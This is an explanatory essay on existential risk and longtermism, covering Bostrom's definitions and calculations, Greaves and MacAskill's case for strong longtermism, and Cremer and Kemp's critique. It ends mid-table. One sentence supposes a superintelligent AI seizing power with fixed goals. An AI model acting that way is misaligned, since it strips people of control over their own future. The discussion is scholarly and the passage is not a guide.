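# Critiques of longtermism and of the techno-utopian approach to existential risk

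## What existential risk, longtermism and the techno-utopian approach are

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other outcome that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The two ideas developed together, largely at Oxford, and shaped existential risk studies, a small academic field whose researchers work on dangers such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI).

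"Techno-utopian approach" is a critics' term. Cremer and Kemp (2021) used it in *Democratising Risk* for what they took to be the founding outlook of existential risk studies, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Both worked in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought the academic study of human extinction was commendable and overdue, but objected to the philosophical positions that came with it.

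### Defining existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its current meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The probability is subjective, based on our best estimate at the time. Bostrom therefore counts the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere and nobody could be sure it wouldn't. We now know that this was physically impossible.

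Bostrom reworded the definition in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, to refer to "premature" extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote the old and new versions together in the book-chapter version of *Democratising Risk*. The added word "premature" leaves room for an ending that comes after intelligent life has done what it could. "Desirable", also added, makes a value judgement explicit, since someone has to decide which developments are desirable, and critics of the definition start from that judgement.

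Bostrom's insistence on permanence creates its own difficulty. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, describe a case in which a global totalitarian state oppresses its citizens for a time and then collapses, and humanity carries on. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because nothing permanent has happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, wanted a definition that could cover it, so they defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

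For example, suppose the future is worth 100 units if humanity stays free and nothing if tyranny lasts for ever, and that freedom looked secure until the regime seized power. If the regime then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting for ever, the future's expected value falls that day from 100 to 10. The fall is just as large even if the regime later collapses by luck.

The best-known definition of an existential risk comes from Ord (2020), who describes it in *The Precipice* as one that threatens the destruction of "humanity's longterm potential". According to *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that destruction can take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals, the environment or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*, as he explains in a passage reproduced in Convergence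 Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. He describes the scale of humanity's potential at the start of the book: hundreds of millions of habitable years on Earth, and perhaps trillions of years among the stars.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, on the best understanding of "potential", defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential is equivalent in theory to defining it as a loss of expected value, though she admits that she has no watertight argument for this. If she is right, Ord's plainer definition implicitly requires the same judgments as the technical one. To say how much potential an event destroys, we need some view of which futures were possible, how likely each was, and how good.

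None of these definitions equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. A global tyranny that lasted as long as the species did would count as an existential catastrophe even if it didn't cause extinction. On Bostrom's account, *Homo sapiens* could also go extinct without an existential catastrophe, for example if humans gradually turned themselves into another kind of intelligent being.

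Global catastrophic risk is a separate category, which researchers define in several ways. One definition that Beard and Torres collect sets the threshold at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage. Bostrom contrasts existential catastrophe with a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which he calls extremely horrible but classes as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

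### Bostrom's four classes and technological maturity

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. These replaced a more colourful set from 2002, which they match only approximately.

| Class (2013) | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | *Bang*: extinction in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate |
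| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off | *Crunch*: human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair | *Shriek*: some posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable |
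| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity and then loses its prospects | *Whimper*: a posthuman civilisation drifts until what we value has all but vanished |

Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for a state close to the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A civilisation in this state has hardly any large gains in capability left to make.

The older classes of existential risk measured failure against posthumanity, meaning beings descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed ours. The newer ones measure it against technological maturity, which sounds more neutral, though much of the substance is the same. Cremer and Kemp point out that a society that lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years, without major technological progress, would still count as an existential catastrophe. Whether it should is one of the main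 disputes.

### The three pillars

**Transhumanism** is the view that using technology to move beyond present human biology is valuable. Beard and Torres quote Bostrom, who describes its "core value" as "having the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms". The beings who explore them might be modified humans, cyborgs or minds running on computers. They would live far longer than we do, perhaps without limit, and would think better and be capable of greater well-being.

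This pillar also helps explain why enthusiasts for technology were the people who began cataloguing the ways technology could kill everyone. On Beard and Torres's account, the tools that transhumanists were counting on were the dangerous ones. Gene editing that might slow ageing, for example, might also help someone build an unnaturally lethal pathogen. Anyone who thinks a wonderful future is possible only with such tools has a strong reason to study how to survive them.

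**Total utilitarianism** is the view that the right act maximises the sum of well-being, including the well-being of people whose existence depends on the act. Ten billion people with 10 units of well-being each have a total of 100 billion units. Twenty billion people with 6 units each have 120 billion, so a total utilitarian prefers the larger, less happy population. By the same arithmetic, extinction is uniquely bad because it prevents every happy life that would have followed. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called it "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Not all utilitarians agree, and Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but be neutral about making happy people, which greatly weakens Sidgwick's conclusion.

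The philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes longtermism from **strong longtermism** in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He describes longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key priority. The publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a thirty-chapter volume edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, gives the weaker claim: "one of the key moral priorities of our time".

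In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2019) argue that in a wide class of decisions, the best option *ex ante*, meaning given what we know beforehand, is one whose effects on the very long-run future are best. Thornley's *Summary* of their argument separates the axiological thesis, which is about how good our options are, from the deontic thesis, which is about what we ought to do. Someone could accept the axiological thesis but reject the deontic one because they think we owe special duties to people alive now.

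The three positions reinforce one another, but none implies the others. Transhumanists expect better lives, total utilitarians hold that the number of those lives matters, and the resulting astronomical totals of future people are much of the reason strong longtermism looks compelling. But someone who only wants ordinary biological humans to keep living well on Earth for the next 100,000 years also has reason to worry about extinction, without accepting any of the three.

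### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp define the approach by three beliefs, which do not line up one to one with the pillars:

1. A maximally developed technological future could contain enormous quantities of value in the utilitarian sense, particularly because posthuman ways of living would be more fulfilling.
2. Failing to realise that value fully, or losing the capacity to realise it, would be an existential catastrophe.
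3. We have an overwhelming moral obligation to see that the value is realised by avoiding such a catastrophe, and this may include exceptional actions.

The first belief combines transhumanism with utilitarianism. The second uses that combination to define risk. Cremer and Kemp most want to undo this step, because it builds a particular ethics into what looks like a technical term. The third belief adds strong longtermism and a clause about exceptional actions that many longtermists would want to qualify.

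They offer this as an ideal type, a model of the common features of a group whose members vary. They compare it to capitalism, which countries practise differently but which we can still discuss in general. They accept that many publications that draw on the approach do not explicitly support every part of it. This makes the description hard to refute with a single counterexample, such as a longtermist who has no interest in posthumans. It also limits the critique, since an objection to one element applies only to authors who rely on it.

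Some people in the field reject the description, replying that there is no such approach or that, if there is one, it certainly does not dominate. Another objection is that the word "utopian" is derogatory and misrepresents how optimistic these researchers are.

The evidence that the techno-utopian approach dominates the field is mixed. Cremer and Kemp report that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, against 24 for one of the few papers that proposed an alternative way of thinking about the risks. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The alternative paper dates from 2018, and scholars often cite a definition without sharing the ethics behind it. Beard and Torres give more direct evidence, estimating that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. They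 add, however, that effective altruism has no prior commitment to transhumanism. The claim of dominance therefore looks well founded for longtermism, but the full three-part approach fits Bostrom's early papers closely and later work more loosely.

### How the field developed

People worried about human extinction long before it became a field of study. After 1945, those who raised the concern were mostly scientists alarmed by their own fields. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan and others warned that smoke from a nuclear war could block out the sun. These scientists usually addressed one danger at a time. Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which treated all the dangers together and shifted attention from the deaths to the future humanity would lose. Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*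 in 2003 and established the Future of Humanity Institute within Oxford's philosophy department in 2005. The institute closed in 2024.

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. The transhumanist wave began around 2002 and centred on Bostrom. Its members classified risks by their main cause (an asteroid, a virus, a badly programmed superintelligence) and looked for ways to break the chain from cause to catastrophe. Bostrom also gave them a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

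The next wave came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It grew from about 2009, when Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. At first the movement focused mostly on fighting poverty and tropical disease. Some members then reasoned that if most of the people who will ever live will live in the future, they could do the most good by improving the future. They ranked causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics ranked highly.

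According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* brought the movement's ideas to general readers.

Researchers in the most recent wave, many of whom came from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy, ask why societies are vulnerable and exposed to hazards. They are less interested in single causes and in maximising future value, and they tolerate a variety of ethical views. Beard and Torres warn against reading the waves as rival schools, since many people have moved between them and the earlier approaches are still in use.

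### Three critiques

Critics object to the techno-utopian approach on different grounds. The democratic critique, which is Cremer and Kemp's main one, is that a small and unusual group has written its own values into the definition of a risk that everybody bears, without the authority to do so. This complaint could be fair even if those values were correct, and Cremer and Kemp concede that a view's popularity does not settle whether it is right. Proponents of the ideological critique attack the values themselves. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, the co-author of the history above, group transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and argue that this family of ideas descends from eugenics and does harm today. Proponents of the structural critique object to explaining risk with a list of dangerous technologies, because they think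 such a list hides the firms, states and economic choices that make the technologies dangerous. Even a committed total utilitarian could agree with them.

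## The case for putting the long-run future first

Defenders of longtermism start from an idea that few people would reject. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an introduction from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that humanity's first priority should be to survive, because a civilisation that survives keeps its chance of solving every other problem. This makes preventing extinction a high priority for almost anyone, but defenders need numbers to show that the far future matters more than everything else in our most important decisions.

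### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered what humanity loses by delaying technological development. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars that now shine on empty space to support people with good lives. On a total utilitarian view, each year without such a civilisation means losing the good lives it could have supported that year.

Bostrom estimated the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). He first assumed digital minds, with each star powering 10⁴² computing operations a second and each simulated human brain needing about 10¹⁷. Together, the stars could then support 10³⁸ people at a time. A century's delay would therefore mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, and a second's delay about 10²⁹ fewer. For readers who doubt that software could be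 conscious, Bostrom also did the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star, and found that a second's delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom took this argument to favour reducing existential risk over developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, expanding into space ten million years late would waste one per cent of it, which is no worse than adding one percentage point to the risk of never expanding. He therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. For standard utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Later writers have mostly followed him. According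 to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, they typically use the phrase for the cost of failed or flawed expansion into space, not for the cost of delay.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that value adds up across people, and that a life doesn't count for less because it comes later. Bostrom thought weaker versions of the last two assumptions would be enough. But ranking safety over speed also depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom considered a "person-affecting" form of utilitarianism, in which obligations are to people who exist now or will exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by about 40 years for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He considered that loss comparable to those from poverty and disease, which made it very important but not more important than everything else.

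If some people alive today might live to enjoy the settlement of space, they could gain enormously, but only if the technology comes before they die. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian always chooses safety.

### Bostrom's sum of 2013

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom made the argument in terms of expected value. His cautious estimate, which leaves out space travel and digital minds, assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

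The better-known calculation uses Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience in emulated brains, which he converts to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Some readers mistake the first figure for a number of people. Bostrom gives the estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and supposes that we can cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives.

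The factors don't give that answer. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², which is 10⁻²⁰. The sum is therefore

10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

which is ten billion times the figure Bostrom printed. Anyone who misreads 10⁵⁴ as a number of lives gets 10³², and is out by a factor of a trillion. A puzzled reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, also started from 10⁵² lives and couldn't reproduce the result. The slip understates Bostrom's own case, and correcting it is unlikely to change anyone's mind, since 10²⁰ lives already dwarfs the number of people who have ever lived.

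### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill wanted an argument that would hold with much smaller numbers. In the 2021 version of their paper, they limit their claim to the most important decisions we face, by which they mean how a society or a person should spend money not tied to a particular cause, and which career to choose. They define the far future as everything after about a century from now, and hold that in these decisions any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They don't deny that we can do a lot of good sooner.

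"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares near-term and long-term benefits, using insecticide-treated bednets as its benchmark for near-term good. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper acknowledges that some more speculative project might do better, and it leaves aside work on factory farming because including it would require comparing humans with other animals.

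Greaves and MacAskill then argue that the expected number of future people is vast. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Settling the solar system raises this to 10²⁷, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds raises it to 10⁴⁵. Because these figures differ so much, their average depends almost entirely on the largest one that we take at all seriously. For example, a 0.01 per cent credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people on its own. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and 10¹⁸ as a low one. They also use a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes zero probability of space settlement or digital minds.

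A large future is no reason to act if we can't affect it, and the effects of most actions may fade. Greaves and MacAskill call this second claim the washing-out hypothesis and accept it for some decisions. They reply that the world can enter "persistent states", which last for a very long time once they begin. Extinction is one example, and another is rule by a superintelligent AI with fixed goals, which might have seized power itself or inherited it from a dictator. If the world could soon enter one of these states, and we can change the odds, the effect lasts as long as the state does.

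Their estimates of how many lives $100 would add or save, or the equivalent in value, are as follows.

| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴ future people) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
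| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The pandemic row shows how they reach these numbers. They put the risk of extinction from a pandemic over the next century at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion would cut that risk by one per cent, or roughly 1 in 2.2 million. Dividing that reduction by the 2.5 billion lots of $100 in the budget, then multiplying by 10²⁴ people, gives about 200 million expected lives saved per $100.

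In the last column, which avoids speculation about galaxies, only AI work beats bednets, and the AI row has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1 to 10 per cent that they attribute to experts, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least one per cent of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists here. The result would have to be 4,000 times too high for bednets to match AI work, which is a wide margin, but the result is still a guess. The figures also assume that the field is neglected. In 2021, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, and each extra $100 would achieve less in a better-funded field.

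Longtermists can reply that even if nothing we could fund today does more good than bednets, a society could pay for research into better options, or invest the money until one appears. A critic who objects that improving the long-run future is intractable has to show that no better option exists now and that we will almost certainly never find one.

The argument so far assumes total utilitarianism and expected value, and Greaves and MacAskill go on to relax both assumptions. Someone averse to risk has more reason to avert catastrophes, as does someone who gives extra weight to the worse off. A person-affecting view might remove most of the far-future value of preventing extinction, but they reply that AI work changes how good life will be for a large population that will exist in any case. They give the same reply to anyone who expects the future to be bad on the whole. The argument therefore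 relies on AI both when the future is small and when the population ethics is unfavourable to it.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument requires a rate of pure time preference close to zero. Pure time preference means counting well-being for less simply because it comes later. At one per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today. They say that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but that only 38 per cent of economists specialising in the subject agreed in a survey. They think their case is weakest on the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of long-run effects, and the use of expected value when the chance of success is tiny.

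### From what is best to what we ought to do

So far, the argument has been about which options are best. Many people think that we may sometimes do less than the best, because we have a prerogative to favour our own lives and projects, and that we must sometimes refuse to do what is best, because there are constraints against acts such as torture. Greaves and MacAskill therefore give a separate argument about duty:

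1. When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies, and our prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. Our most important decisions today are like that.
3. So in those decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to the best, which by the earlier argument means one that is close to the best for the far future.

They support the first premise by pointing out that people in wartime accept the loss of freedoms they would normally insist on, and that hardly anyone now agrees with Kant that we mustn't lie even to save a friend's life. The second premise is easiest to accept for a donor with a fixed charitable budget, because choosing one charity over another breaks no constraint. They also deny that their view would have justified the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term results, arguing that constraints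 against killing are close to absolute and that there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen disputes the step from what would be best to what we ought to do. He rejects the principle that high stakes make moral constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant, and he appeals to the non-identity problem. Our choices change who will be born, so most future people can't complain that we made them worse off, since they wouldn't have existed had we chosen differently. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who is born, yet governments clearly ought to act on climate change. This reply is a good reason to think we have some duties concerning future people, but a weaker reason to think those duties grow in proportion to the number of people.

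Another objection is that tiny expected benefits to each of many people can't add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that voting and enlisting in the Second World War can be required of us even though they do very little for any particular person. They concede in a footnote that these examples may differ from the choice at issue, because a voter isn't passing up the chance to save many identified people, so the argument about duty looks weaker than the argument about value.

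### Ord's other grounds

In *The Precipice*, Ord adds reasons that don't depend on how many people the future holds. One is our debt to past generations, who left us our languages, medicine and institutions. We can't repay them, but Ord thinks we can honour the debt by handing the inheritance on. He borrows Edmund Burke's picture of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Extinction would also end any chance of making amends for humanity's past wrongs.

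He also judges humanity's character as if it were a single person. A civilisation that takes few precautions against its own destruction lacks prudence and patience, even if it survives by luck. If there is no other intelligent life, human extinction would remove the only beings who can understand the universe or act in it for moral reasons. This argument is much weaker if other civilisations exist, and nobody knows whether they do.

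People who reject total utilitarianism can accept all of these grounds. But none of them yields an astronomical estimate of the value at stake, so these grounds support giving existential risk high but not overriding priority.

### The case from present lives

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that even someone who cares nothing for future generations has reason to want far more spending on preventing catastrophes. They use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

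They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent, which is 1.85 per cent a decade at a constant rate. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

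They propose a package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit works out like this:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people.
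2. Agencies put a value on a life saved by looking at what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion.
4. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so their share is about $517 billion.

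The package is therefore worth its cost even if only the benefits to present Americans count. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost with the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 per cent discount rate and the risk reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, 0.5 percentage points.

The size of the risk reduction is the least certain number here. The argument for it is that, across a large set of possible worlds that fit our evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement. On the most cautious prices used, the package costs more than it is worth if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

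The budget is better supported than the headline figure. They itemise about $320 billion of costs, roughly $300 billion of it for biological threats. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, enough to cover that part of the package without appealing to unprecedented events. Up to $10 billion goes to AI, which accounts for most of the assumed risk.

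### How defenders have shifted

Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists not to ask governments for much more than this. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and hold back useful technologies, all for very small reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't keep it in office.

They also think that longtermists would lose little by asking for less, because cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most effective measures and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Whichever measure came first would remove half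 a percentage point of risk, and the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

Refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, because they do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund them only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay. If longtermists could persuade Americans to contribute $5 each per year, that would raise $1.65 billion.

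In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, reproduced in a forum post called *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”*, Greaves and MacAskill suggested that we can often "simply ignore shorter-run effects" when making decisions. By 2021 they had dropped that phrase from the main text and rested the argument on far-future benefits that we can get without net harm in the near term.

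The 2025 volume is even more open. According to the publisher's description, carried by the bookseller Adlibris (2025), it asks whether we should accept any version of longtermism, and its contributors include critics. Shakked Noy and his father Ilan, both economists, wrote a chapter together. In *Summary thread* (2025), a discussion in which contributors describe their chapters, Shakked says that mainstream economics has not produced much useful longtermist research and won't in the foreseeable future. That is awkward for Greaves and MacAskill, who called for more work on quantities that economists might help to estimate. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill has turned from whether humanity survives to how good its future will be if it does.

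Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to make this concession in private lobbying as well as in public argument. They say that longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that a public that expects longtermists to overreach may shut them out of policy altogether. But the concession applies only to politics, so a longtermist could accept it and still believe that the far future matters most, give her own money accordingly, and try to persuade everyone else.

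## The democratic critique: whose values define the risk

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to respect their fellow citizens' preferences when they lobby governments. Cremer and Kemp think that respect has to start earlier, when researchers decide what counts as an existential risk. *Democratising Risk* argues that researchers can't do this without deciding what sort of future would be good. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of risks from ethics as far as possible, and to give many more people a say in the questions that remain.

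Cremer and Kemp posted the paper in December 2021 and republished it in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The argument and most of the wording are the same. The chapter opens with a new summary, in which they say bluntly that the techno-utopian approach suits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to the risk. The main substantive change is to their proposal for dividing up the field.

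### Values inside the definition

Cremer and Kemp think that existential risk, whether defined by Bostrom, by Ord or in terms of expected value, can't be estimated without a view about what makes the future valuable. A seismologist, by contrast, can estimate the chance of an earthquake without any view about what makes a city good. All three definitions treat the loss of future value as the tragedy, and the suffering and death of people who already exist as secondary.

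Cremer and Kemp find Bostrom's definition of existential risk the easiest to argue with. He says openly that the future he wants is technological maturity, so a reader who disagrees knows what to reject. "Potential" and "expected value" look neutral because each reader can interpret them differently, but Cremer and Kemp think Ord interprets them much as Bostrom does. In the last chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord dwells on settling space and transforming humanity. He also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they say he doesn't explain why farming, cities or writing would bring us closer to our potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent.

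When Cremer and Kemp announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that a future in which nearly half of all children die is abhorrent. This answers the example well, because anyone who cares about children has a reason to dread the permanent loss of modern medicine. Ord's classification is therefore weak evidence of transhumanism. But the commenter still had to appeal to a value to classify the case, and the original complaint was that such classifications depend on values.

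Cremer and Kemp also compare how the field treats two technologies. Researchers who work on biological risks are often willing to stop or delay dangerous research, such as experiments that make pathogens more transmissible. Ord ranks AI as the greatest risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommends research into safe AI over halting or delaying AI. Cremer and Kemp suspect that the field treats AI differently because it wants AI, since the techno-utopian future requires AI but not enhanced viruses. They mention another explanation, that bans are more feasible in biology, but say that nobody has made a convincing case for it. An obvious start to that case is that AI has far more commercial uses, so a ban would be a greater loss on almost any ethical view. The comparison is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish what motivates the recommendations.

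Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and reflect at length on its potential afterwards, but we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we have some idea of what it is. Cremer and Kemp accept that this matters little for extinction or a nuclear winter, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. It matters more when people disagree about whether a change protects our potential or threatens it. A transhumanist, for example, may see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else sees it as a relief.

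### How severe, how permanent, how probable

Two researchers who apply the same definition of existential risk to the same facts should get the same answer. To do that, they need thresholds. Cremer and Kemp ask how much of humanity's potential an event must destroy, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable the event must be before we call it an existential risk.

If a nuclear war would leave a 5 per cent chance that humanity never rebuilds industry, and a future without industry is worth half as much as one with it, the war destroys 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, of the future's expected value. A historian who puts that chance at 60 per cent gets 30 per cent. If she also thinks a future without industry is worth nothing, she gets 60 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe requires the loss of a "large fraction" of expected value,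 and it isn't clear whether 30 per cent is large. So people can disagree about whether the same war is an existential catastrophe, and somebody who hears only their conclusions can't tell whether they disagree about history or about ethics.

Vagueness alone is not a serious flaw in a definition. Cremer and Kemp concede that any inclusive definition will be somewhat ambiguous and any way of sorting risks partly arbitrary. The usual thresholds for a global catastrophe, such as the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, are also arbitrary, but anyone can check whether an event meets them. Replacing "large fraction" with a number would help less, because people would still disagree about the value being measured.

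### Dividing the field in four

Cremer and Kemp propose to split existential risk studies into four inquiries:

- **Extinction ethics** is the study of how good or bad human extinction would be, on different moral views.
- **Existential ethics** is the study of how good or bad different forms of society would be.
- **Catastrophic risks** covers the causes and probability of global catastrophes.
- **Extinction risks** covers the causes and probability of human extinction, including the part that lesser catastrophes might play.

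Cremer and Kemp regard the two kinds of ethics as mostly philosophy and the two kinds of risk as mostly science. In their 2021 paper, existential ethics meant comparing possible futures and relating them to human potential. In their 2024 chapter, they explicitly extend it to how societies should be organised now. They also suggest starting with a list of the dystopias that most moral views would reject, since people may agree on those before they agree on what our potential is. This suggestion was in a footnote in the 2021 paper, and the chapter moves it into the main text.

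Ord's best-known estimate, a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, is a good test of the scheme. Journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, and Cremer and Kemp cite a 2020 *New Yorker* article as an example. But the figure also includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which people survive. Ord breaks it down by cause rather than by outcome, so readers can't work out how much of it is extinction.

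Suppose the 17 percentage points consisted of 7 for extinction, 4 for a collapse without recovery and 6 for dystopia (an invented split). Under the four-part scheme, a scientist of extinction risk would publish the 7. A reader who shared Ord's values could add the other 10, while a reader who thought a simple farming life perfectly acceptable might add only the 6 for dystopia. Both readers would know that their disagreement was about ethics.

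The 6 points for dystopia are harder to place. A permanent world tyranny might kill relatively few people, so it would be neither an extinction nor a catastrophe of the usual kind, and neither branch of risk science would cover it. Existential ethics covers whether such a society is bad, not how likely it is, so somebody would still have to estimate the probability. Cremer and Kemp say that existential ethics would supply the grounds for defining an existential risk, so the estimate would presumably come after that. That would be a fifth inquiry, and it would mix facts and values just as the present field does, but only in the cases that need it, and readers would know about the mixture.

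### Who works in the field and who pays

If some values will always remain in the analysis, it matters whose they are. Cremer and Kemp think the field is an elite as the political theorist Hélène Landemore defines one, a group that has decision-making power and that random selection would be unlikely to produce. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and analytic moral philosophers dominate its senior ranks. Cremer and Kemp describe it as more or less homogeneous in class, nationality, religion and several other respects, but they give no head count and note that many academic disciplines are homogeneous too. The one demographic survey they cite, in which 90 per cent of respondents were men, covered members of a transhumanist association in 2007, so it is weak evidence about who studies existential risk.

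They have more evidence about money. Cremer and Kemp collected these examples in 2021.

| Recipient or purpose | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, at its start | Elon Musk | $10 million |
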